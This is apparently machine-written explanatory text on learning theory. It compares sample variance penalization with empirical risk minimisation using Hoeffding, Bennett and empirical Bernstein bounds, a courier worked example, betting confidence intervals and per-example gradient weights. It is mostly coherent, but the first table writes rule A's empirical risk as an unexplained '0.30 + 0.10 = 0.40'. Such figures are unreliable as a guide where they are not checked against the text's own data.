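# Sample variance penalization compared with empirical risk minimisation

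## Choosing a predictor from finite data

Sample variance penalization (SVP) is a machine learning method for choosing a prediction rule from a limited number of examples. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the rule with the lowest average error on those examples. SVP adds a penalty for how much the errors vary from one example to the next, so it can choose a rule with consistent errors over one with a slightly lower average but more variable errors. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) introduced the method. The comparison between SVP and ERM depends on how reliable a rule's average error on a finite sample is when the rule was chosen because of that average.

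### Risk and empirical risk

A predictor, which theory papers usually call a hypothesis, is a rule that takes an input and returns a prediction. A loss function compares each prediction with the actual outcome, giving zero for a perfect prediction and larger numbers for worse ones. Classification commonly uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The class is the set of predictors under consideration, which the analyst chooses before looking at the data.

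The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh example. It can't be computed because the probability distribution of the examples is unknown. ERM instead chooses the predictor in the class with the lowest empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n training examples. The theory assumes that these examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The excess risk of the chosen predictor is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class, so the best predictor in a class has zero excess risk even if its risk is high.

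Suppose a courier company compares three rules for predicting when a parcel will arrive. It scores all three on the same ten past deliveries, and the loss is the error in hours, capped at one. The last two columns below show values assumed for the example, which the company could not know.

| Rule | Losses on the ten deliveries | Empirical risk | Risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
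| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

ERM chooses B, which has the highest risk of the three. On any delivery, B is equally likely to be exactly right or at least an hour out, but by chance it missed on only three of these ten.

### Luck and the size of the search

Such luck is fairly common. A rule like B misses three times or fewer in ten about 17% of the time. If the company had twenty such rules with independent errors, the chance that at least one would do so is about 98%, and ERM would pick a lucky one. As the list grows, no individual rule gets worse, but the minimum of the noisy averages falls further below the typical average. Abu-Mostafa makes the same point with coins in lecture slides on learning from data. A fair coin flipped ten times has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads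 every time, but if 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes an extreme case of overfitting, in which a predictor returns the training label for any input in the sample and 0 for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero on every sample, but its risk in the book's example is 1/2, the same as random guessing. If a class is rich enough to contain such predictors, empirical risk gives ERM no useful basis for choosing a predictor from it.

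The effect also occurs in practice. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of one language model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best score therefore tends to get a higher score even if the variants are identical. The size of the increase depends on how correlated the variants' scores are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the best of 27 related variants needs the same correction as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation. They also tested 394 leads of one model over the next on another public leaderboard, and only three were statistically significant,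 even before correcting for selection.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 the inequality that learning theory uses most often to limit this kind of luck. Write R(f) for the risk of a predictor f and Rₙ(f) for its empirical risk. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then for any one predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

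Here δ is the chance of failure the user will accept. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the result in a few lines. Because the losses are bounded, the expected value of exp(tn(R(f) − Rₙ(f))) is at most exp(nt²/8) for every t > 0. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, then implies that R(f) − Rₙ(f) exceeds s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). This bound is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the width.

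With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.039. With ten examples it is 0.39, so the gap of 0.20 between B's risk and its empirical risk is well within the bound.

There is a catch, which Alquier spells out. The inequality holds for a predictor that someone picks before seeing the sample, and ERM picks its predictor by looking at the sample. The repair is to make the statement cover every predictor in the class at once. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. In a class of M predictors, each one exceeds the margin s with probability at most exp(−2ns²), so the chance that any of them does is at most M exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all f in the class together,

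R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

A uniform bound of this sort applies to whichever predictor ERM chooses. Its width grows slowly with the number of predictors, M, which enters only through its logarithm. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.039 for one predictor, 0.062 for a hundred and 0.092 for a million. The union bound is pessimistic when predictors tend to fail on the same examples, because it adds up overlapping events as though they were separate, but it needs no assumption about how the predictors are related. For infinite classes, some measure of complexity replaces M. A crude approach is to count the rules a computer can store. A rule with d parameters of 64 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(64d) members, whose natural logarithm is about 44d.

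The uniform bound justifies ERM. Suppose every predictor's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk. The predictor ERM chooses then has risk at most ε/2 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best predictor's, which is at most ε/2 above the best predictor's risk. The excess risk is therefore at most ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David convert this into a sample size of 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε². For M = 100 predictors, an excess risk of at most 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1,659 examples.

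The width in Hoeffding's inequality depends only on n, δ and M, so it is the same for every predictor. Maurer and Pontil consider this its drawback and write that it leaves "a uniformly blurred view" of the class. Adding the same number to every empirical risk does not change their order, so a cautious user who picks the predictor with the lowest upper bound on its risk makes the same choice as ERM. This method can lead to a different choice only if the bound's width varies between predictors.

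### Slow and fast rates

Solving the sample-size formula for the excess risk gives a value that shrinks like 1/√n. At this slow rate, halving the excess risk takes four times as many examples. At the fast rate, which is 1/n up to logarithmic factors, it takes about twice as many. In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) trace the distinction to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who studied ERM with the 0–1 loss. ERM achieves the fast rate if some predictor in the class has zero risk; otherwise, the best guarantee that covers every distribution is the slow rate.

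If the best predictor has zero risk, the predictor that ERM chooses makes no errors on the sample. A predictor with risk above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such predictor makes no errors is at most M exp(−εn), so ln(M/δ)/ε examples are enough to make this chance at most δ. For the hundred predictors above, this reduces the number of examples needed from 1,659 to 77. For a target excess risk of 0.01, the number falls from about 166,000 to 761.

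*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learning algorithm for binary classification whose guarantee is the best possible, up to constant factors, at every value of the lowest risk in the class. The guaranteed rate is fast when that risk is zero, slow when it is well above zero, and intermediate in between.

These rates are guarantees across many distributions, and ERM can do far better on any single problem. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves that for a finite class of classifiers and one fixed distribution, ERM's excess risk falls exponentially in n. The couriers' rules A and B illustrate why the two results are compatible. With B's risk at 0.50 and A's at 0.40, ERM would practically never choose B after 1,000 deliveries. If B were still an all-or-nothing rule but had a risk of 0.41, ERM would choose it about one time in four. The slow rate comes from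 problems like this, which exist at every sample size, where the gap is of order 1/√n and so small that ERM regularly picks the worse rule.

### Bennett's inequality

In 1962 George Bennett had published an inequality that takes account of how much the losses vary. In the form that Maurer and Pontil use, again for losses between 0 and 1 and one predictor fixed beforehand, it reads: with probability at least 1 − δ,

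R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( 2V(f) ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n),

where V(f) is the true variance of the predictor's loss. For large n the last term is negligible, and the width is 2√V(f) times Hoeffding's, that is, proportional to the standard deviation. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/4, so this factor is at most 1, and it can be much smaller. If the variance is zero, only the last term remains and the width shrinks like 1/n. A union bound extends the inequality to a finite class by putting M/δ in place of 1/δ, as before.

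In the courier example, suppose the true standard deviation of the loss is 0.06 for A and 0.50, the largest possible, for B. After 1,000 deliveries and with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's width is 0.039 for both rules, while Bennett's is 0.006 for A and 0.040 for B. A's interval is narrow even though its risk is not low, since A is typically off by 24 minutes. A predictor whose risk is close to zero must have a small variance, because its losses cannot fall below zero, but a predictor with a small variance can still have a high risk. The classical fast-rate result therefore gives no improvement for a class whose best member is like A.

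The company cannot apply Bennett's inequality directly, because V(f) depends on the same unknown distribution as the risk. It could use an upper limit on the variance from outside knowledge, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states the closely related Bernstein inequality in terms of such a limit. Without that knowledge the only safe limit is 1/4, which makes the first term equal to Hoeffding's width, so the bound is no tighter than Hoeffding's.

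Inserting the sample variance into the formula is not safe either. A rule that is exactly right on four deliveries in five and an hour out on the others has a risk of 0.20, but about 11% of the time it makes no errors in a sample of ten. Its empirical risk and sample variance are then both zero, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives an upper limit of 0.10, half the true risk. The bound therefore fails more than twice as often as the 5% it allows. A valid bound must also account for error in the variance estimate.

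Maurer and Pontil proved a version of Bennett's inequality that uses the sample variance instead of the true variance, with somewhat larger constants to account for the estimation. They then proposed choosing the predictor that minimises the empirical risk plus a multiple of the sample standard deviation of its losses divided by √n. They argued that this method achieves the fast rate in some problems where ERM achieves only the slow one.

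## The empirical Bernstein bound

The bound that Maurer and Pontil prove as their Theorem 4 covers one predictor that the analyst chose before seeing the sample, with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( 2Vₙ(f) ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here Vₙ(f) is the sample variance of the predictor's losses, with divisor n − 1. Maurer and Pontil write it without the mean. If Zᵢ is the loss on the i-th example, they sum (Zᵢ − Zⱼ)² over all pairs i < j and divide by n(n − 1). Everything on the right-hand side comes from the data or from the user's choice of δ.

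The formula replaces the true variance V(f) in Bennett's inequality with the sample variance and ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), and its last term is more than seven times as large. It is called an "empirical Bernstein bound" because it uses an estimate of the variance in a Bernstein-type inequality.

### Bounding the standard deviation

The proof first needs a limit on how far the sample variance can fall below the true one.

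Hoeffding's inequality could supply such a limit, but its margin for the variance is of order 1/√n, however small the variance is. When the variance is near zero, this becomes a margin of order n^(−1/4) on the standard deviation. Bennett's inequality multiplies the standard deviation by a factor of order 1/√n, so the final bound would contain a term of order n^(−3/4), which rules out the fast rate.

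Maurer and Pontil use a property called self-bounding instead. A function of n independent observations is self-bounding if changing any one observation lowers its value by at most 1, and if the squares of the largest possible drops, summed over all n observations, are at most a constant a times its value. When that value is small, changing one observation can therefore lower it only slightly. In 2006, Maurer proved a bound on the probability that a self-bounding function falls far below its mean.

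The function here is nVₙ. Replacing the loss Zₖ by any other value between 0 and 1 lowers nVₙ by at most

Dₖ = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (Zₖ − Zⱼ)².

At most n − 1 terms of the sum are nonzero, and each is at most 1, so Dₖ is at most 1 and the first condition holds. Since Dₖ lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than Dₖ itself. The Dₖ add up to 2nVₙ, so the second condition holds with a = 2. Maurer and Pontil improve this to a = n/(n − 1), which is close to 1 for large n, using a lemma based on the fact that (x − y)²(1 − (x − y)²) is never negative when x and y lie between 0 and 1.

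Write V for the true variance. Maurer's result then gives, for any s > 0,

Pr( V − Vₙ > s ) ≤ exp( −(n − 1)s² / (2V) ).

The true variance stands in the denominator of the exponent, so the estimate is more precise when the variance is small. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V − √V · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ) ≤ Vₙ.

This is a quadratic inequality in the standard deviation σ = √V. Completing the square gives

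σ ≤ √Vₙ + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ).

This is one half of Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 10. The other half uses the same margin to limit how far √Vₙ can exceed σ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.077 for any σ.

The empirical Bernstein bound now follows in a few lines. Allow Bennett's inequality a failure probability of δ/2 and Theorem 10 the other δ/2. By the union bound both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With L = ln(2/δ), Bennett's inequality reads

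R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n).

Replacing σ by its upper limit √Vₙ + √(2L/(n − 1)) gives the main term √(2VₙL/n) plus √(2L/n)·√(2L/(n − 1)), which is at most 2L/(n − 1). Adding the L/(3n) from Bennett's inequality gives at most 7L/(3(n − 1)), the last term in the theorem. Six sevenths of that term comes from estimating the variance. The error in σ is of order 1/√n and is multiplied by √(2L/n), so it adds only a term of order 1/n to the bound.

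This proof requires independent losses, but they need not share a distribution. Gao and Zhou (2013) later showed that n can replace n − 1 in the last term for samples of five or more, an improvement that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes as slight.

### Comparison with Hoeffding's inequality

The table gives the width of each bound (the amount it adds to the empirical risk) for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, assuming the sample variance equals the true variance.

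| Variance of the loss | Hoeffding | Bennett, variance known | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 0.12 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's at a variance of 0.01, but a third wider at 0.25, the largest variance possible. The two bounds are equal at a variance of about 0.12, or a standard deviation of 0.35. Under the 0–1 loss, a classifier has that variance when it errs on about 14% of examples, so Hoeffding's inequality is tighter for error rates between 14% and 86% at this sample size.

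The crossing point depends heavily on n because the last term shrinks faster than the others. It is 0.017 for 100 examples and 0.18 for 10,000, and it approaches 0.20 as n grows. With fewer than 52 examples, the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than Hoeffding's even if the sample variance is zero. For two-sided 95% intervals, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, put the limiting threshold at a standard deviation of 0.458, or a variance of 0.21.

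In the courier example, the last term alone is 0.96 after ten deliveries, so the bound is valid but almost uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. After 1,000 deliveries, the width is 0.014 for rule A, whose standard deviation is 0.06, and 0.052 for rule B.

An analyst can't compute both bounds and report the smaller one at the original confidence level, because either might fail. Splitting δ between them fixes this and widens each bound only modestly. With δ = 0.025 for each bound, the smaller of the two widths is 0.020 at a variance of 0.01 and 0.043 at a variance of 0.25.

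### Many predictors at once

For a class of M predictors, a union bound puts 2M/δ in place of 2/δ. This is Maurer and Pontil's Corollary 5. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class,

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( 2Vₙ(f) ln(2M/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2M/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Each predictor now has its own width, as intended. The constants stay the same, but the main term grows with the square root of ln M and the last term with ln M itself. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, the width for a hundred predictors is 0.032, against 0.062 from Hoeffding's inequality with the same union bound. For a million predictors it is 0.060 against 0.092. The reduction in width falls from about a half to about a third. The variance below which the empirical Bernstein bound is narrower also falls, from 0.12 for one predictor to 0.07 for a million.

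An infinite class requires another way of counting. Maurer and Pontil use covering numbers, which measure how many predictors in a class are distinguishable on a finite set of examples. Take any 2n examples. Each predictor produces a list of 2n losses on them. Now look for a small collection of lists such that every predictor's list lies within 1/n of some list in the collection, in every entry. The covering number N is the size of the smallest such collection, for the 2n examples that require the largest one. Their Theorem 6 holds for n ≥ 16. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class,

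R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( 18Vₙ(f) ln(10N/δ) / n ) + 15 ln(10N/δ) / (n − 1).

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n examples. For any given predictor, the single-predictor bound holds on this second sample with probability greater than one half. If some predictor violates the new bound on the real sample, its results on the two samples therefore differ widely with probability greater than one half. This difference depends only on the 2n losses in the two samples, so a union bound over the N lists in the collection is enough.

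The proof compares one sample with the expected value and then the expected value with the other sample, and the deviations from the two steps add up. As a result, the 2 under the square root becomes 18, which triples the main term, and the 7/3 in the last term becomes 15. If N were 100, the width at a variance of 0.01 and 1,000 examples would be 0.19, about six times what Corollary 5 gives for a hundred predictors. Theorem 6 is therefore more useful for what it implies about rates than as a numerical guarantee. For the linear predictors used in Gaussian kernel methods, ln N grows no faster than (ln n)^(3/2), so the bound still shrinks almost like 1/n when a predictor's sample variance is zero.

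### Bandits, stopping rules and PAC-Bayes

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári proved a bound of this type before Maurer and Pontil, in a 2007 report on multi-armed bandits. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and learns only the payoff of the option chosen. A common strategy is to pick the option with the highest upper confidence limit. If the limits account for variance, the player can drop a poor option with steady payoffs after fewer trials.

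Their proof applies Bernstein-type inequalities to the mean and to the squared deviations. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) restates the result. The older inequality has ln(3/δ) where Theorem 4 has ln(2/δ), and a factor of 3 in the last term instead of 7/3. At 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, its width is 0.021, compared with 0.017 for Theorem 4. However, it holds simultaneously for every sample size up to n, while Theorem 4 holds only for one sample size fixed in advance.

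Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert used the empirical Bernstein bound in 2008 for empirical Bernstein stopping, a method that keeps sampling until the bound shows that the estimate is accurate enough. The method needs fewer samples when the variance is small, and the user does not have to know the variance beforehand.

A confidence sequence is a set of confidence intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, derive one that has an explicit formula and remains valid when the mean drifts over time. In their experiments, it is looser than the best earlier formula at small sample sizes and becomes tighter at roughly 500 to 1,000 observations.

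A different extension changes the term that accounts for choosing a predictor from a class. PAC-Bayes bounds, the subject of Alquier's tutorial, apply to a predictor that the user draws at random from a distribution ρ over the class. The user fixes another distribution, the prior π, before seeing the data, and may then choose ρ freely. In place of ln M, the bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average under ρ of ln(ρ/π). If π gives equal weight to M predictors and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is exactly ln M. It is smaller if ρ spreads its weight over many of them.

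Tolstikhin and Seldin's *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (2013) combines the two ideas. It uses the same self-bounding property to bound the variance averaged over ρ, then inserts the result into a PAC-Bayes version of Bernstein's inequality. The paper compares the new bound with the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, a stronger baseline than Hoeffding's because its width already shrinks as the empirical risk falls. The new bound can be significantly tighter when the average sample variance is below about 0.7 times the empirical risk. It offers no advantage under the 0–1 loss, because a classifier with risk R has variance R(1 − R), which is close to R when R is small.

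The gain comes with predictors whose losses are steady but not small, such as the couriers' rule A. Tolstikhin and Seldin constructed such a case by fitting linear rules to outcomes that follow an S-shaped curve with little noise. The fit is systematically wrong, so the losses are moderate to high but vary little. Their bound was tighter there than the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, except in samples of fewer than about 1,000, where the 1/n term dominated. In a separate numerical comparison with a divergence of 18, their bound was between about 0.3 and 2.5 times as wide as the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, depending on the risk, the variance and the sample size.

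### Tighter bounds since 2009

Theorem 4 is loose in two ways. The first comes from the 2 in ln(2/δ), which enlarges the main term however large n is. For two-sided 95% intervals, it makes the limiting width 9% larger than that of Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. Splitting δ unevenly, with a share of only 1/ln n for the variance estimate, removes this excess in the limit, but the effect is small at ordinary sample sizes. At 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this split reduces the width from 0.052 to 0.049 at a variance of 0.25 and hardly changes it at a variance of 0.01.

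The second source of looseness is the last term, which dominates in small samples and for predictors with little variance. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids it by replacing the formula with a procedure. For each candidate value m of the mean loss, a gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each loss Zᵢ, chooses a stake λᵢ using the earlier losses. The outcome multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − m). If the mean is m, the game is fair and the expected amount stays at one unit. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then finishes with 1/δ units or more with probability at most δ. The confidence set consists of all values of m for which the gambler finishes with less than 1/δ units.

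Hoeffding's proof amounts to a similar game with the multiplier exp(t(Zᵢ − m) − t²/8). This multiplier's expected value is usually below 1, whereas the betting game's is exactly 1, and the difference makes Hoeffding's interval wider than necessary.

The gain is clearest when every loss in the sample is zero. A gambler who stakes the maximum on low losses multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) each time, which excludes every m above 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.26 after ten examples and 0.003 after 1,000, compared with 0.96 and 0.009 from Theorem 4. A gambler who staked less would do somewhat worse on this sample and better on others. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations of four kinds of distribution, the betting intervals were narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in every setting.

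Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a closed-form empirical Bernstein interval that removes the 9% excess. The next table shows the large-sample limit of √n times the half-width of a 95% interval, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. The last row is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which has no finite-sample guarantee.

| Interval | General σ | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
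| Hoeffding | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Empirical Bernstein, Theorem 4 | 2.96σ | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Closed-form interval of 2020 | 2.72σ | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Normal approximation | 1.96σ | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Shekhar and Ramdas prove that, in the limit, the betting interval is at least as narrow as the closed-form one. They also derive a lower bound on the width of any valid interval and show that the betting interval's width is within a factor of 2 of that bound, apart from a logarithmic term.

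In the ordinary betting strategy, the gambler can reach the target and then lose the money again. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, prevent this by stopping once the target is reached. They also recalculate each stake from the number of rounds left and the factor by which the gambler's money must still grow. When applied to Hoeffding's inequality, these changes never widen the interval and sometimes narrow it. Voráček and Orabona prove that a simpler version of their algorithm attains the width of Bernstein's inequality with a known variance, up to a factor that tends to 1. At the 95% level, the normal approximation is still considerably narrower than the Bernstein interval, as the table shows.

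Two papers from 2026 address the remaining gap. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* constructs a betting interval whose width reaches the normal benchmark for independent, identically distributed data and which is valid in finite samples. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* compares five leading intervals on five distributions and finds that one proposed by Gaffke in 2005 is the shortest at every sample size it examines. The interval from Theorem 4 is about 50% wider than the last row of the table in large samples, and the excess is much greater in small samples.

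There is also now a tighter bound on the standard deviation than Theorem 10. The proof of Theorem 10 in effect replaces the variance of the squared deviation (Z − μ)², where μ is the mean loss, with σ², which is always at least as large. In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025) instead estimate the variance of the squared deviation from the data. In the limit of large samples, their margin for the variance is at most half of Maurer and Pontil's, and almost eight times smaller for losses spread evenly between 0 and 1. In simulations with this distribution and two others, their intervals for the standard deviation were always narrower.

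This large gain improves the risk bound much less, because the error in the standard deviation affects only its last term. For evenly spread losses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound in Theorem 4 has a width of 0.033, and knowing the variance exactly would reduce it only to 0.023.

The older bound is more practical when the goal is to choose a predictor rather than report an interval. A betting interval requires a numerical search over candidate means for every predictor in the class. Theorem 4 and Corollary 5 need only the average and standard deviation of each predictor's losses, so they are easy to turn into a selection criterion.

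## The penalised rule and the predictor it selects

Sample variance penalization chooses the predictor f in the class that minimises

Rₙ(f) + λ √( Vₙ(f) / n ),

where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the second term disappears and SVP reduces to ERM. Statisticians call √(Vₙ(f)/n) the standard error of the average loss. It estimates how far the empirical risk of a fixed predictor typically lies from its true risk. SVP therefore picks the predictor with the lowest average loss plus λ standard errors.

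Minimising the empirical Bernstein bound for a class of M predictors is equivalent to minimising the SVP objective with λ = √(2 ln(2M/δ)), because the bound's only other term, 7 ln(2M/δ)/(3(n − 1)), is the same for every predictor. For δ = 0.05, λ is 2.96 for two predictors, 4.07 for a hundred and 5.92 for a million. The covering-number bound for infinite classes gives a λ of 13.4 if the covering number is 100.

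In practice λ is often smaller than that. Maurer and Pontil used 2.5 in a simulation with 500 predictors, where the formula gives 4.45. At 2.5 the formula would require a failure probability above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for their setting. Shivaswamy and Jebara, in *Variance Penalizing AdaBoost*, point out that the factor in front of the variance depends on the complexity measure, δ and n, so the relative weight of the two terms is hard to set in advance. They treat the factor as a tuning parameter and choose the value with the lowest error on validation data. If λ = 0 is among the candidates, this procedure can select ERM.

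### How the choice depends on the sample size

Suppose predictor A's losses have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, predictor B's have an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and these values stay the same as the sample grows. ERM selects B at every sample size because B has the lower average loss. The table shows the SVP objective for λ = 2.5.

| n | λ/√n | Objective for A | Objective for B | SVP chooses |
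|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.3125 | 0.3900 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.3040 | 0.3216 | A |
| 7,656 | 0.029 | 0.3014 | 0.3014 | tie |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.3013 | 0.3000 | B |

The selected predictor changes at the sample size n where λ times the difference in standard deviations, divided by √n, equals the gap in average loss. Here √n = 2.5 × 0.35/0.01 = 87.5, so n is about 7,700. Doubling λ would quadruple this n, and doubling the gap would divide it by four.

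With 100 examples, B's standard error is 0.04, four times its lead of 0.01, so the data hardly show which predictor has the lower risk. That alone is no reason to prefer A, because the empirical risk of a high-variance predictor may overestimate its true risk as easily as underestimate it. Maurer and Pontil raise this objection themselves, and their formal answer is a bound on SVP's excess risk that depends on the variance of the best predictor.

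Part of the answer is that a search over many predictors is likely to find one with a low average loss by chance. Suppose the class contains A, with a true risk of 0.30, and a hundred predictors with independent errors, each with a true risk of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.40. After 100 examples, the luckiest of the hundred will typically have an average loss of about 0.22, two and a half standard errors below its true risk. ERM selects that predictor, but its SVP objective is about 0.32, slightly above A's 0.3125, so SVP selects A.

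The same thing happens with the courier company's ten deliveries, where ERM chose the lucky rule B over rule A. The sample standard deviations are 0.067 for A and 0.48 for B, so SVP chooses A for any λ above 0.76.

Each predictor can be plotted as a point, with the standard deviation of its loss on the horizontal axis and its average loss on the vertical axis. ERM selects the lowest point. SVP selects the first point that a line with slope −λ/√n touches as it moves up from below, so it can only select a predictor on the lower-left edge of the cloud of points. As n grows, the line flattens and SVP's choice moves along this edge towards ERM's. Since λ and n enter only through λ/√n, for a given cloud, quadrupling the sample has the same effect as halving λ.

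### The weight of each training example

Most predictors have adjustable parameters, and a training algorithm improves them by following the derivative of the objective. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, m for the average loss and s for the sample standard deviation. Changing ℓᵢ by a small amount changes m by 1/n of that amount and s by (ℓᵢ − m)/((n − 1)s) of it. The derivative of the SVP objective with respect to ℓᵢ is therefore

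wᵢ = 1/n + (λ/√n) · (ℓᵢ − m) / ((n − 1)s) ≈ (1/n) [ 1 + (λ/√n) · (ℓᵢ − m)/s ].

In training, ERM gives every example the weight 1/n. SVP raises the weight of examples with above-average losses and lowers the weight of those with below-average losses, in proportion to their distance from the average in standard deviations. With n = 100 and λ = 2.5, an example whose loss is two standard deviations above the average has 1.5 times its ERM weight, and one whose loss is two standard deviations below has half. With n = 10,000 and the same λ, these factors are 1.05 and 0.95. The extra weight on high losses can be a disadvantage if extreme losses are common.

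The weights add up to 1 because the deviations from the average cancel, and the weighted average of the losses equals the SVP objective. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, reach essentially the same weights by finding the reweighting of the sample, within a limited distance of equal weights, that maximises the average loss. This reweighting shifts each weight in proportion to ℓᵢ − m, provided that no weight becomes negative.

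Under SVP, a loss has a negative weight when it lies more than about √n/λ standard deviations below the average. For n = 100 and λ = 2.5 the threshold is four standard deviations, so for predictor A in the table, any loss below about 0.10 has a negative weight. Reducing such a loss makes the objective worse, so a training algorithm that follows the derivative will tend to raise the loss.

For example, suppose a predictor has a loss of 0.5 on each of 100 examples, so its objective is 0.5. If its loss on one example drops to 0 and the other 99 losses stay the same, the average loss falls to 0.495, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.05. With λ = 2.5, the objective rises to 0.5075.

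The weights cannot be negative when λ ≤ 1. In a sample of n, no loss can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations below the average, and at that distance the exact weight is (1 − λ)/n. However, the bound leads to values of λ well above 1. The convex version of SVP requires the weights to be non-negative for every λ.

Shivaswamy and Jebara avoid negative weights in a different way. Their algorithm builds on AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and trains each new one on weighted examples, with the weights wᵢ in proportion to the current exponential loss. They minimise the squared average loss plus λ times the variance, with λ between 0 and 1, and train each new classifier on the weights

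uᵢ = λnwᵢ² + (1 − λ)wᵢ.

At λ = 0.5, an example with twice the average weight under AdaBoost gets three times the weight of an average example, and one with half the average weight gets 0.375 times. Both terms are positive, so the weights remain positive. This λ is on a different scale from the one in the SVP formula and would have to shrink like 1/√n to match a fixed λ there.

### Losses with only two values

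Under the 0–1 loss, the penalty adds no information. If a classifier errs on a fraction r of the training examples, its sample variance is r(1 − r) · n/(n − 1), and the SVP objective is

r + λ √( r(1 − r) / (n − 1) ).

Both terms of the SVP objective increase with the training error r as long as r is below one half, so SVP and ERM rank all classifiers in this range in the same order, whatever the value of λ. With n = 100 and λ = 2.5, classifiers with error rates of 20% and 21% have objectives of 0.301 and 0.312, a slightly wider gap than the 0.01 under ERM.

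As the training error r rises above one half, the variance falls again, so SVP can prefer a classifier that makes more errors. For example, a classifier that errs on all 100 examples has an objective of 1.000, while one that errs on 95 has 1.005. The objective is concave in r, so SVP selects a classifier with either the lowest or the highest training error in the class. If at least one classifier has a training error below one half and λ² is less than n − 1, SVP selects a classifier with the lowest, as ERM does.

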